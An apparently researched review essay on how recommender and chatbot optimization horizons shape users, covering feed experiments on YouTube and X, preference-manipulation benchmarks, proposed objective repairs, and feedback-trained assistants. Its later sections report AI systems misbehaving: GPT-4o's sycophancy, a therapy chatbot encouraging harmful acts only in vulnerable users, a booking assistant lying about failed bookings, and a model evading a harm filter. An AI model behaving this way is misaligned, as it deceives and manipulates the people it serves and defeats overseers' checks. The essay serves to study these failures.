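Other audits have found political skews in recommendations. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Haroon and others that used 100,000 bots and argued that YouTube directed right-wing accounts towards extreme content, although extremity rose only slightly from one video to the next. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that 323 bot experiments over 27 weeks collected more than 280,000 recommendations, which skewed towards Republican content. The researchers also estimated what the bots would have seen if TikTok had based its recommendations only on likes, shares and similar counts, to check that popularity alone didn't explain the skew.

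In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in the X feeds of 715 US users with the values those users said they held. As the title indicates, they attribute the mismatch to value tensions in what people engage with. The comparison measures how far a feed departs from people's stated values, but not whether it changes those values.

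### One session on a copy of YouTube

To study how one-sided recommendations affect people, Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, participants watched a starting video and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version. Participants answered surveys a week before the session and immediately after it. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

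Liberal videos made up 6 percentage points more of liberals' choices with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones, and 12 points less of conservatives' choices. But people picking at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the slanted version offered more videos from one side. The conservatives' shift is therefore what we would expect if their exposure changed but their taste did not. Every group still picked videos from its own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict.

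Slanted recommendations barely changed people's attitudes. The researchers scored each person's policy views from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. Nearly all the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The choice of starting video had clearer effects on moderates, so the surveys could detect persuasion when it happened.

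In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The effects of the two kinds of sequence on attitudes did not differ detectably. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new, so some of their beliefs may have changed even though their policy views did not.

This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations rapidly radicalize large numbers of viewers, but a single session provides little evidence about slow change. Suppose each session moves a viewer's opinion by 0.01, which is too little for these experiments to detect. The long-term effect depends on how much of that shift fades between sessions, which a single-session experiment can't measure. If half of the accumulated shift fades before the next session, nightly viewing will never move the viewer's opinion by more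 than 0.02. If none of it fades, 50 sessions will move it by 0.5, or half the scale.

The site also didn't personalize recommendations to each person's viewing history, and the researchers varied the slant of the recommendations rather than the algorithm's optimization horizon. Liu and colleagues mention another study that followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users over time. Nudges led them to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

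### Seven weeks on X

The clearest evidence that a live feed can change attitudes comes from a 2023 experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). According to a summary by Nature Asia, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks and surveyed them before and after. Some participants had previously used the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

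Switching on X's algorithm increased people's engagement with the platform. It also made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had little effect on opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. They kept following those accounts after switching to the chronological feed, so the activists' posts could still reach them.

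People may keep following an activist they no longer care about, because unfollowing takes effort and they can simply scroll past. Having them build a new list of accounts from a neutral menu would be a better test of their tastes. The asymmetry may also partly reflect differences between the two groups, because people on the chronological feed had presumably chosen it. Random assignment makes comparisons fair within each group, but not between them.

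The researchers found no detectable effect on which party people identified with. In its summary of the study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may shift within weeks, while deeper political identities may take much longer to change.

These results also change how we should read the best-known earlier experiment. In a study conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election, turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes, according to Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*. Switching off X's algorithm also changed little, so Facebook's may already have affected attitudes in ways that three months without it didn't undo.

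Researchers can also alter a live feed without the company's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that intercepts posts before they appear on X, in batches of 35 that include five ads, and sends them to the researchers' server. The server identifies the political posts, reorders them and returns the new feed, sometimes with a survey question inserted.

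One study found that reordering hostile political posts changed affective polarization, or how people feel about the other party compared with their own. This links attitudes to a particular kind of post, which a comparison of two whole feeds can't do. However, a survey question shown in the feed may partly measure anger at the post just above it.

Neither experiment on X varied the optimization horizon. A chronological feed doesn't optimize anything, so comparing it with an algorithmic feed tests whether ranking matters, but not how long the ranking's optimization horizon should be. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues did find effects that outlasted the treatment, but it varied people's incentives and didn't change their feeds.

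### Understanding users or exploiting them?

When a new recommender gets more clicks than an old one, it may be better at predicting what people like or at exploiting their weaknesses. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) introduces a benchmark to distinguish these explanations. The benchmark uses simulated users, some following hand-written rules and others modelled on logs from real services.

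The benchmark first shows each simulated user every item alone and records how likely she is to click on it. The items with the highest probabilities count as her favourites. A recommender then arranges the items, and the benchmark measures the click rate *C* and the share of clicks that go to favourites, *F*. It compares both with an "unbiased" ranking by initial preference, marked *U*:

$$\text{Manipulation Score} = \exp\left(\max\left\{\frac{F_U-F}{F_U+F},\,0\right\}+\max\left\{\frac{C-C_U}{C+C_U},\,0\right\}\right)$$

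A score of 1 means the recommender got no more clicks than the unbiased ranking, and at least as large a share of its clicks went to favourites.

One simulation shows how the arrangement of items alone can exploit people. In it, a traveller slightly prefers a fast, expensive trip to a slow, cheap one. When she sees only these two, the paper's formula gives a 39% chance that she picks the fast trip and a 35% chance that she picks the slow one. Adding a third trip that is slower and more expensive than the slow one changes these chances to 24% and 33%, because the bad option makes the slow, cheap trip look like a bargain. This works within a single list, so a myopic system can benefit from it.

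The other simulations used search results, a set of topics, and items from a games company. The "planner" chooses topics by the predicted total clicks over the rest of the interaction.

| Simulation | Recommender | Click rate | Clicks on favourites | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Scores items separately | 20.1% | 74.7% | – |
| Search | Considers the whole list | 20.3% | 72.9% | – |
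| Topics | Unbiased | 36.3% | 66.9% | 0.002 |
| Topics | Planner | 38.6% | 28.0% | 0.020 |
| Games | Unbiased | 43.8% | 100% | 0.65 |
| Games | Reinforcement learning | 55.2% | 56.8% | 0.77 |

Preference shift measures how much the user's ranked list of favourites has changed, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely different list).

In the search simulation, the recommender that considered the whole list got about 203 clicks per 1,000 items, compared with 201 for the simpler one. But clicks on favourites fell from about 150 to 148, so the entire gain came from other items. An ordinary product test would have recorded only the rise in total clicks.

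### How far the benchmark supports its conclusion

The benchmark defines a favourite as something a user is likely to click on when she sees it alone, so it treats clicks as a true reflection of what people want at that moment. A feed that showed people the clickbait they were most likely to click on could therefore get a perfect score.

A recommender can also get a bad score by recommending poorly. Suppose the unbiased ranking sends 80% of clicks to favourites, and a poor recommender sends only 40% while getting no extra clicks. Its score is 1.40. In the search simulation, a policy that searched every possible order for the most clicks scored 1.38, so by score alone the poor recommender looks slightly more manipulative. The score doesn't account for whether the platform gains, even though Zhu and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires it to.

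The games simulation shows why a comparison group matters. A recommender that always ranked items by users' initial preferences still produced a preference shift of 0.65, and reinforcement learning added only 0.12. Zhu and colleagues conclude that "real users can be manipulated", but the users they studied were models trained on real logs, and such models may mispredict how people react to feeds that are not in the logs.

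The topics simulation comes closest to comparing horizons. Over 20 rounds, the planner got fewer clicks than the unbiased recommender in the first nine and more from the tenth onwards, and it shifted preferences about eight times as much. But the two differed in more than their horizons. The unbiased recommender followed the user's original interests instead of maximizing immediate clicks, and only the planner used information about each topic's quality.

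That information matters because high-quality items used less of the simulated user's time budget, which kept her on the service longer. The planner got its extra clicks partly by leading users towards better topics, which supporters of a longer horizon would count as a success. Zhu and colleagues call it manipulation because preferences changed and the platform gained. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that people sometimes welcome a change in their own tastes. Neither clicks nor the size of the shift in preferences can show whether users welcomed it.

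The same simulation also included a model that only predicted clicks but took the user's recent clicks into account. Half of its training data came from the planner. Its results were close to the planner's, with a click rate of 38.3% and only 32% of clicks on favourites. A myopic system may therefore pick up some of a planner's behaviour from training on the planner's logs, which matters when comparing the two on a real platform.

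### The missing experiment

None of the studies in this section varied the optimization horizon with real people. Stray and colleagues list both optimization for long-term outcomes and the causal effects of recommenders as open problems. An experiment that addressed both would randomly assign people to two feeds that differed only in horizon.

Both feeds would draw on the same posts, use the same kind of model, explore equally often and be trained on the same reward, for example one point per click. The myopic feed would have γ = 0. The long-horizon feed would discount only between sessions, with an effective horizon of, say, 100 sessions. Each would have to learn only from its own users, or the myopic feed could pick up the long-horizon feed's behavior. More feeds with different horizons would help, because Carroll and colleagues showed that influencing users can increase reward at intermediate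 horizons only. A group with a chronological feed would help detect changes that all the ranked feeds cause.

The test would have to run past the end of the longer horizon. A horizon of 100 sessions lasts about three months for a daily user and nearly two years for a weekly user.

Researchers would measure preferences away from the app, starting before anyone saw the new feed. They could ask people how much time they wanted to spend and which interests they hoped to develop or avoid. They could also have everyone choose from the same set of videos or magazine subscriptions, and give people some of what they picked. They would repeat these measures every few months, including with people who had left the app.

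At the end, everyone still using the service would get the same feed for several weeks. If the groups still chose differently from the identical set after that, a lasting change in taste would explain the difference better than recent exposure would.

The experiment would support the hopeful view if the long-horizon group came back more often, spent its time closer to the way it had originally wanted and was still glad of it a year later. If people came back more often but moved away from what they had wanted, the critics would have a real example. If they sincerely preferred the result, as Alice did, the experiment would show that the horizon had changed them but not whether the change was good.

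The experiment would probably need a platform's help. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in a survey measure would take about 6,300 people per group, and detecting 0.02 would take about 39,000. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough people even for sessions of less than half an hour. A browser extension could deliver the feeds without a company's cooperation, but it can only reorder posts that X has already selected, and the one used on X works only in Chrome and Edge. Training a planner on slow effects would also take far more data than a few thousand volunteers could provide.

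A null result would be informative only if the two feeds had behaved differently. If the long-horizon feed had learned to show much the same posts as the myopic one, similar preferences in the two groups would not be evidence about what a more capable planner might do.

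## Can the objective be repaired so that a long horizon is safe?

Until someone runs such an experiment, a company that wants its recommender to plan over months would be wise to assume that the system will change users whenever doing so raises its reward. The company could try to redesign the reward so that changing users no longer raises it. Two groups of researchers have developed ways to do this and tested them in simulation.

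### Penalizing changes in what users want

*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems*, the 2021 paper that objected to myopia, outlined the idea. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed it into a full method in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The method begins by forecasting how a new recommender would change people.

The forecast comes from ordinary logs of what a service showed and what users chose. A neural network estimates each user's current preferences from her history and uses them to predict her next choice. The researchers test a new recommender by letting it pick a feed, simulating the user's choice, adding both to her history and repeating. The logs don't record preferences, so the researchers have to assume a rule that links preferences to choices.

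They then need a standard for which changes are acceptable. They use two baselines, which they call "safe shifts". One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender at all. The penalty grows when the items she chooses suit her current preferences better than they suit the baselines. After some algebra, the training objective becomes

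$$\sum_t E\left[\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{random}})\right]$$

Here *r̂*<sub>*t*</sub>(*u*) is the engagement value of the item chosen at step *t*, judged by preferences *u*. The three terms use her current preferences, her initial preferences and the preferences she would have had with a random feed. The weights are ν₁ and ν₂.

With equal weights, the penalized objective works like adding up an item's scores from three versions of the same person. Suppose one item scores 9 with the version the feed has shaped and 1 with each of the others, while a second item scores 5 with all three. Ordinary training favours the first item, but the penalized objective favours the second, which totals 15 against the first item's 11.

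The researchers tested this on simulated users who start with similar tastes. Users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. The table shows how much engagement each recommender got, measured by each standard. The myopic recommenders have γ = 0 and the long-horizon ones γ = 0.99.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Total |
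|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement but led users to items they would originally have found worthless. With the penalty, the longer horizon gave the best total, because a system that plans ahead can avoid showing items now that would change users' preferences later. But the penalized systems were trained to maximize that total, so the result shows that the training worked, not that users were better off. The penalty also cut the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%, to less than the ordinary myopic system's. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree with them.

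Those results rely on exact knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the researchers trained and scored the long-horizon systems with the learned forecasts instead, the penalized one still did better. However, the forecasts were least accurate for the unpenalized system, the one it was most important to catch, giving it a total of 7.17 when its true total was 3.36. The penalty can't discourage a change that the forecasts miss, and their errors probably grow with the horizon, because each simulated step builds on the one before and takes users further from anything in the logs.

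The choice of baseline also matters. Using a person's initial preferences as the baseline discourages them from ever coming to love opera, and the researchers say they don't want a system that keeps people's tastes fixed. The random feed allows some change, but it isn't neutral. If most uploads to a service are celebrity gossip, a person's "natural" preferences would be those of someone who had watched a lot of it. For longtime users, the company would also have to reconstruct what they wanted before they joined.

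### Removing the reward that passes through the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes not counting the reward that comes from changes in the user, rather than penalizing the changes themselves. It calls a part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

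Their objective scores an action *a* by the reward it would bring if the delicate state developed as it would have after some default action *ā*:

$$E\left[U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})\right]$$

*U* is the total reward, and *Z*<sub>*ā*</sub> is the course the delicate state would take after the default. In an influence diagram, this amounts to deleting every arrow from the decision to the user's preferences.

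In an invented two-day example, a reader clicks on an ordinary article with probability 0.4 each day, for a total of 0.8 expected clicks. She clicks on an infuriating article with probability only 0.1 today, but it leaves her so worked up that tomorrow's probability rises to 0.75, for a total of 0.85. A system with a two-day horizon would show the infuriating article. The path-specific objective keeps tomorrow's probability at 0.4 in the calculation, so the infuriating article scores only 0.5 and the system would show the ordinary one.

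A system with a path-specific objective can still respond to changes it had no reason to cause. In a small test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects a reward of 10. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way round for a reward of 1. If the person has ended up in the river anyway, it takes the short path. A recommender with this objective would show cooking videos to someone who had taken up cooking, but would gain nothing by getting her to take it up or by stopping her.

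The method protects people only if their preferences are also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable preference to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already face influences from many directions.

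In their own simulation, interests are not stable, because users become more interested in whatever they see. They reused the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues, but selected learners by a score that ignored gains from changed interests. Interests still drifted, though more slowly than under ordinary selection and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

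If the default is right, the objective removes the incentive at any horizon, but the default is hard to estimate. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single step. A company can show a woman an infuriating article, but it can't observe what she would do next week if she had read it and it had left her unchanged. Designers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions, especially for the long horizons that the method is meant to make safe.

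### Eight ways to score a person who changes

Both repairs rely on a version of the user other than the present one. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives that differ in whose judgement counts. They use Dynamic Reward MDPs, which are models in which a user's own scoring can change.

| Objective | What it maximizes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The score the user gives each step at the time | Permits influence that makes her easier to satisfy |
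| Final reward | The score she gives all the steps at the end | Permits even more influence, because her earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The score she would have given every step at the start | Locks in old preferences, yet can still push her away from them |
| Natural shifts reward | The score she would give if the system had left her alone | Can't value improvements on that course, and still permits some harmful influence |
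| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Forbids useful change and often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | Her present score for the next step only | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | The score of one version of her that the designers choose | Requires them to know which version is right, and can push her away from it |
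| ParetoUD | A plan that every version of her likes at least as much as inaction, and that no other such plan improves on | Forbids useful change when the versions disagree |

Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences prevents the system from raising its reward by changing the standard it is scored by, but it can also reward the system for keeping those preferences fixed. In the cooking game described earlier, a robot with this objective would stop a player who loves delivering plates from ever delivering an onion, in case she came to enjoy it.

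The same objective can also change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry, which makes him stop wanting to be a poet, and keeps him there however miserable he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues place both technical repairs closest to the natural shifts objective, which scores each new piece of clickbait as the reader would have if the system had never shown them any. Such a reader would still trust the site, so the score doesn't fall when the real reader becomes disillusioned. The objective therefore omits the delayed loss that was supposed to make a long horizon correct clickbait.

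The 2022 penalty still counts the current user's score, but that may not be enough to stop clickbait from beating honest news. In the earlier invented example, a trusting reader gave clickbait 8 and news 5, and a disillusioned one gave clickbait 0. If both baseline versions of the reader still trust the site, an endless run of clickbait scores 0 + 8 + 8 = 16 per step once she is disillusioned, while honest news scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15.

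A path-specific objective could avoid this if the designers left trust out of the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues did something similar in their simulation. They treated users' interests as delicate but counted loyalty, reasoning that a service may earn loyalty by being good. On a real platform, however, a nightly habit also looks like loyalty, so designers have to separate satisfaction from habit before they can write the objective. Counting all return visits would leave the incentive to form habits in place, while counting none would remove the system's reason to avoid driving people away.

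ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, lets every version of the user veto anything she scores lower than the system doing nothing. Suppose a beginner scores a language course at 12 and no course at 10, while the fluent speaker she would become scores them at 30 and 5. The system may teach her. If the beginner scored the course at 9, the system could not teach her, however grateful she would later be. A longer horizon makes this rule stricter rather than more dangerous, because the system could turn her into more kinds of person and each of them gets a veto. In Bob's case, the system can only do nothing, because his natural and conspiracy-minded selves disagree about everything.

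Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective will be right in every setting. They note that people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count, and hope that AI systems can too. A friend who knows Derek well can reasonably do without such a theory, but a company still has to give its recommender some number to maximize.

### What platforms can do now

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's 2025 guidance treats the settings users choose as the most reliable evidence of what they want in the long run, and doesn't require a model of how preferences change. Where those settings are missing, a platform can look at which accounts people follow, survey some users and predict the answers of the rest, or give weight to actions that take thought or effort. Few people adjust settings or answer surveys, so the institute also suggests having small groups discuss in depth what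 the feed should optimize.

In their report for the institute, Moehring and colleagues argue that there are alternatives to both today's feeds and chronological ones. They want platforms to disclose how their feeds work, offer better defaults and assess long-term effects. They also recommend holdouts of 12 months or more.

The evidence that such measures change outcomes is patchy. Time limits cut phone use in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, but they restricted apps rather than changing a feed. Complaints fell when Meta ranked videos partly by a survey-based prediction. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that result from an experiment that altered people's feeds with alternative ranking algorithms. The researchers could change feeds only on desktop computers, and they predict larger effects if a platform adopted such algorithms, partly because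 creators would adapt. Lower polarization also isn't the same as higher user value.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far platforms have adopted the Knight-Georgetown Institute's proposals. Large platforms were already using surveys and long holdouts before 2025, but companies rarely reveal how much weight they give the results. In a later commentary, the institute describes six promising trends in feed design but notes that companies still often build algorithms to maximize short-term engagement. The European Commission's unfinished case against TikTok pushes in a similar direction to the proposals, but it doesn't prescribe a training objective.

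Each of these measures can weaken if a system optimizes for it over a long horizon. Surveys are the clearest example, because a system rewarded for next year's answers gains by making people easier to please, as Alice's assistant did. Even if the system doesn't influence people, choosing items by their predicted answers improves the real answers less than the predictions suggest. If predictions correlate with real answers at 0.2, the figure one platform gave, the item with the highest prediction out of 1,000 will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in its predicted answer but only about 0.65 above average in its real one.

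Follows take more thought than clicks, but a feed can also influence whom people follow, as X's feed did in the seven-week experiment. A ranker that treats such follows as evidence of lasting preferences would count the effects of its own recommendations as what users want.

Settings hold up better, provided the system can't override them to gain reward. If a user blocks gambling videos, a longer horizon doesn't make showing them profitable. But the system could still gain by leading the user to lift the block. Alice's request to refuse her fast food was a setting of this kind. Delaying changes to settings would help against a passing impulse, as it did with the phone limits, but not against a slow change of mind.

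The institute's other suggestion, having outsiders survey users about regret, is harder to game if the company never trains or selects its rankers on the answers. Once teams earn bonuses for lower regret, they will keep whichever formulas reduce it, including any that work by changing what people regret. Even a survey that nobody optimizes can miss someone whose wishes have changed along with her feed, because she may no longer regret what she watches.

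## What happened when AI assistants were trained on users' reactions?

A chatbot has many more ways to please someone than a feed does, because it writes a new reply each time instead of choosing among existing posts. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which developers first train to predict text and later adjust with reinforcement learning. In that later stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, each reply receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers have usually based the reward on the judgements of paid annotators who follow written guidelines. They have also tried basing it on ordinary users' reactions, such as whether they gave a thumbs-up, sent another message or returned the next day. Like clicks, these reactions are engagement proxies that can diverge from user value.

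### Training on hearts

Users of Meta's AI assistant can respond to a reply with a heart, and do so for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. They used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Giving hearts to an extra 10% of replies was associated with 8% higher odds of being active that week.

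In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on heart reactions received 28% more of them than a version trained without this reward. Its tone became bubblier, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Because users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, the model started adding sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" under heavy optimization.

The reward still scored one reply at a time, so choosing a signal that correlates with retention didn't lengthen the training horizon. Hearts earned by cheerful goodbyes may also predict whether someone will return less well than the hearts in the original data did. Even if hearts made people stay, a 28% increase in hearts from a base of 0.1% would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

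### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not say how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

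OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the company's launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It later promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try new models early, and block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good.

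OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said the company would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Others have proposed much the same remedy for clickbait. OpenAI's longer account of May 2 doesn't include this remedy among the planned changes.

### Would return visits have caught the problem?

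Later reporting suggests that users also returned more often to the sycophantic version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company by April 2025. OpenAI tested several versions of the update on users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH validated people too readily and did too much to keep them talking, but OpenAI released it.

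If this account is right, OpenAI selected for retention in the way described earlier for ranking formulas. It trained the model using scores for individual replies, then chose a version whose users came back more often. The account doesn't show that return visits were part of the training reward.

A test lasting months might have favoured a different version, but OpenAI withdrew HH within days. Many users complained immediately, and if they had eventually left, a longer test would have measured the loss, as longer tests did for clickbait. But the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and some people used ChatGPT for many hours a day that spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it, including three who died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, but they show that people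 may keep returning to a service while coming to serious harm.

Some users were also unhappy when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated them less. They said they felt as if they had lost a friend. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, it said that 0.1% of users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people and described a revolt among them. They may have stayed with GPT-4o because it served them well, or because months of talking to it had changed what they wanted from a chatbot.

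### Simulated users who could be manipulated

The year before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on users' ratings might do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new conversations with the updated model. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from individual examples marked good or bad, so it doesn't need users to compare two replies.

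Within a few rounds of training, a therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. When its booking tool failed, a booking assistant told customers their tickets were booked, because they couldn't see the error and gave worse ratings when the assistant admitted one.

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning that those users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them.

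A hypothetical example shows why targeting vulnerable users is the best strategy for maximizing ratings. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by one point and lowers anyone else's by one point. If 2% of users are vulnerable, encouraging everyone lowers the average rating by 0.96 points, while encouraging only the vulnerable raises it by 0.02, which a company that looked at averages would see as a tiny improvement.

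Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change in the model trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable. Real harms can also be concentrated in 2% of users or fewer. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people.

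Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour fell little, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Its scores on safety tests still improved, so the remedy could make a harmful model look safe. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the booking assistant learned a behaviour that got past the filter. Instead of lying about failed bookings, it discouraged customers from travelling, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

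All of this happened with a horizon of one or two turns. In a two-turn setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation, which could lead them to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. The researchers admit that this set-up is unrealistic, but it shows that two turns can be enough to reward a system for changing what someone does.

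Further short runs with horizons of up to 10 steps showed no significant increase in harm. Training was unstable with horizons that long, so this is weak evidence that longer horizons are safe.

### Do larger models resist?

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models, ranging up to 14 billion parameters, in modified versions of three of these settings. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model behaved towards them than towards the rest.

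In the therapy setting, larger models exploited vulnerable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. Larger models exploited vulnerable users more when a general-purpose chatbot gave advice (0.81) or answered political questions (0.72). The researchers traced the reversal to features of the settings, such as whether the model was told to act as a therapist and whether it was told about a user's vulnerability or had to infer it. Larger models may be better both at recognizing that they shouldn't harm a patient and at guessing what an unfamiliar user wants to hear.

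The training method also affects whether a model learns harmful behaviour. Eshuijs and colleagues had each model write five replies to the same message and learn from the differences in their ratings. The 2024 study instead used the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations. If a model writes a harmful reply once in 100 attempts, such a reply has about an 80% chance of appearing among 160 conversations, but only a 5% chance of appearing among five replies. A model that rarely behaves badly therefore has fewer chances to learn that bad behaviour is rewarded when it is trained on five replies at a time. This would protect the model less if a company searched more widely for highly rated replies.

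### Longer conversations or more return visits?

Companion chatbots, which people use for company and entertainment, provide a more direct comparison of short and long measures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) studied the Chai app, where chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The chatbot wrote several possible replies, and a separate model picked the one with the highest predicted engagement. They didn't retrain the chatbot with reinforcement learning.

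Researchers assigned each new user either to one of several chatbots that used different predictions to select replies or to a chatbot without this selection step, then followed the users for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to the chatbot without selection.

| Prediction used to choose replies | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
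| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies to keep the conversation going lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. Avoiding replies that users would reject raised retention roughly twice as much, while barely lengthening conversations. The margins of error on retention were about 4.5 percentage points, and the preprint still has placeholders where some results should be, so the exact figures are tentative.

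*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar split among users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. People with very long sessions had fewer sessions overall, although this doesn't show that long sessions put them off.

The Chai result supports part of the case for longer horizons, because retention responded more to avoiding unwanted replies than to prolonging conversations. But the experiment measured only use, so someone who grew lonelier and relied more on the app would have counted as a success.

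Meta has combined short training horizons with somewhat longer tests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that Meta optimized "directly for product engagement metrics". The training reward scored single replies, mainly by predicting which ones annotators would find more engaging. Meta selected some of the training examples partly by predicting whether a user would write back within 10 minutes. It then compared each new version with the existing one for seven days.

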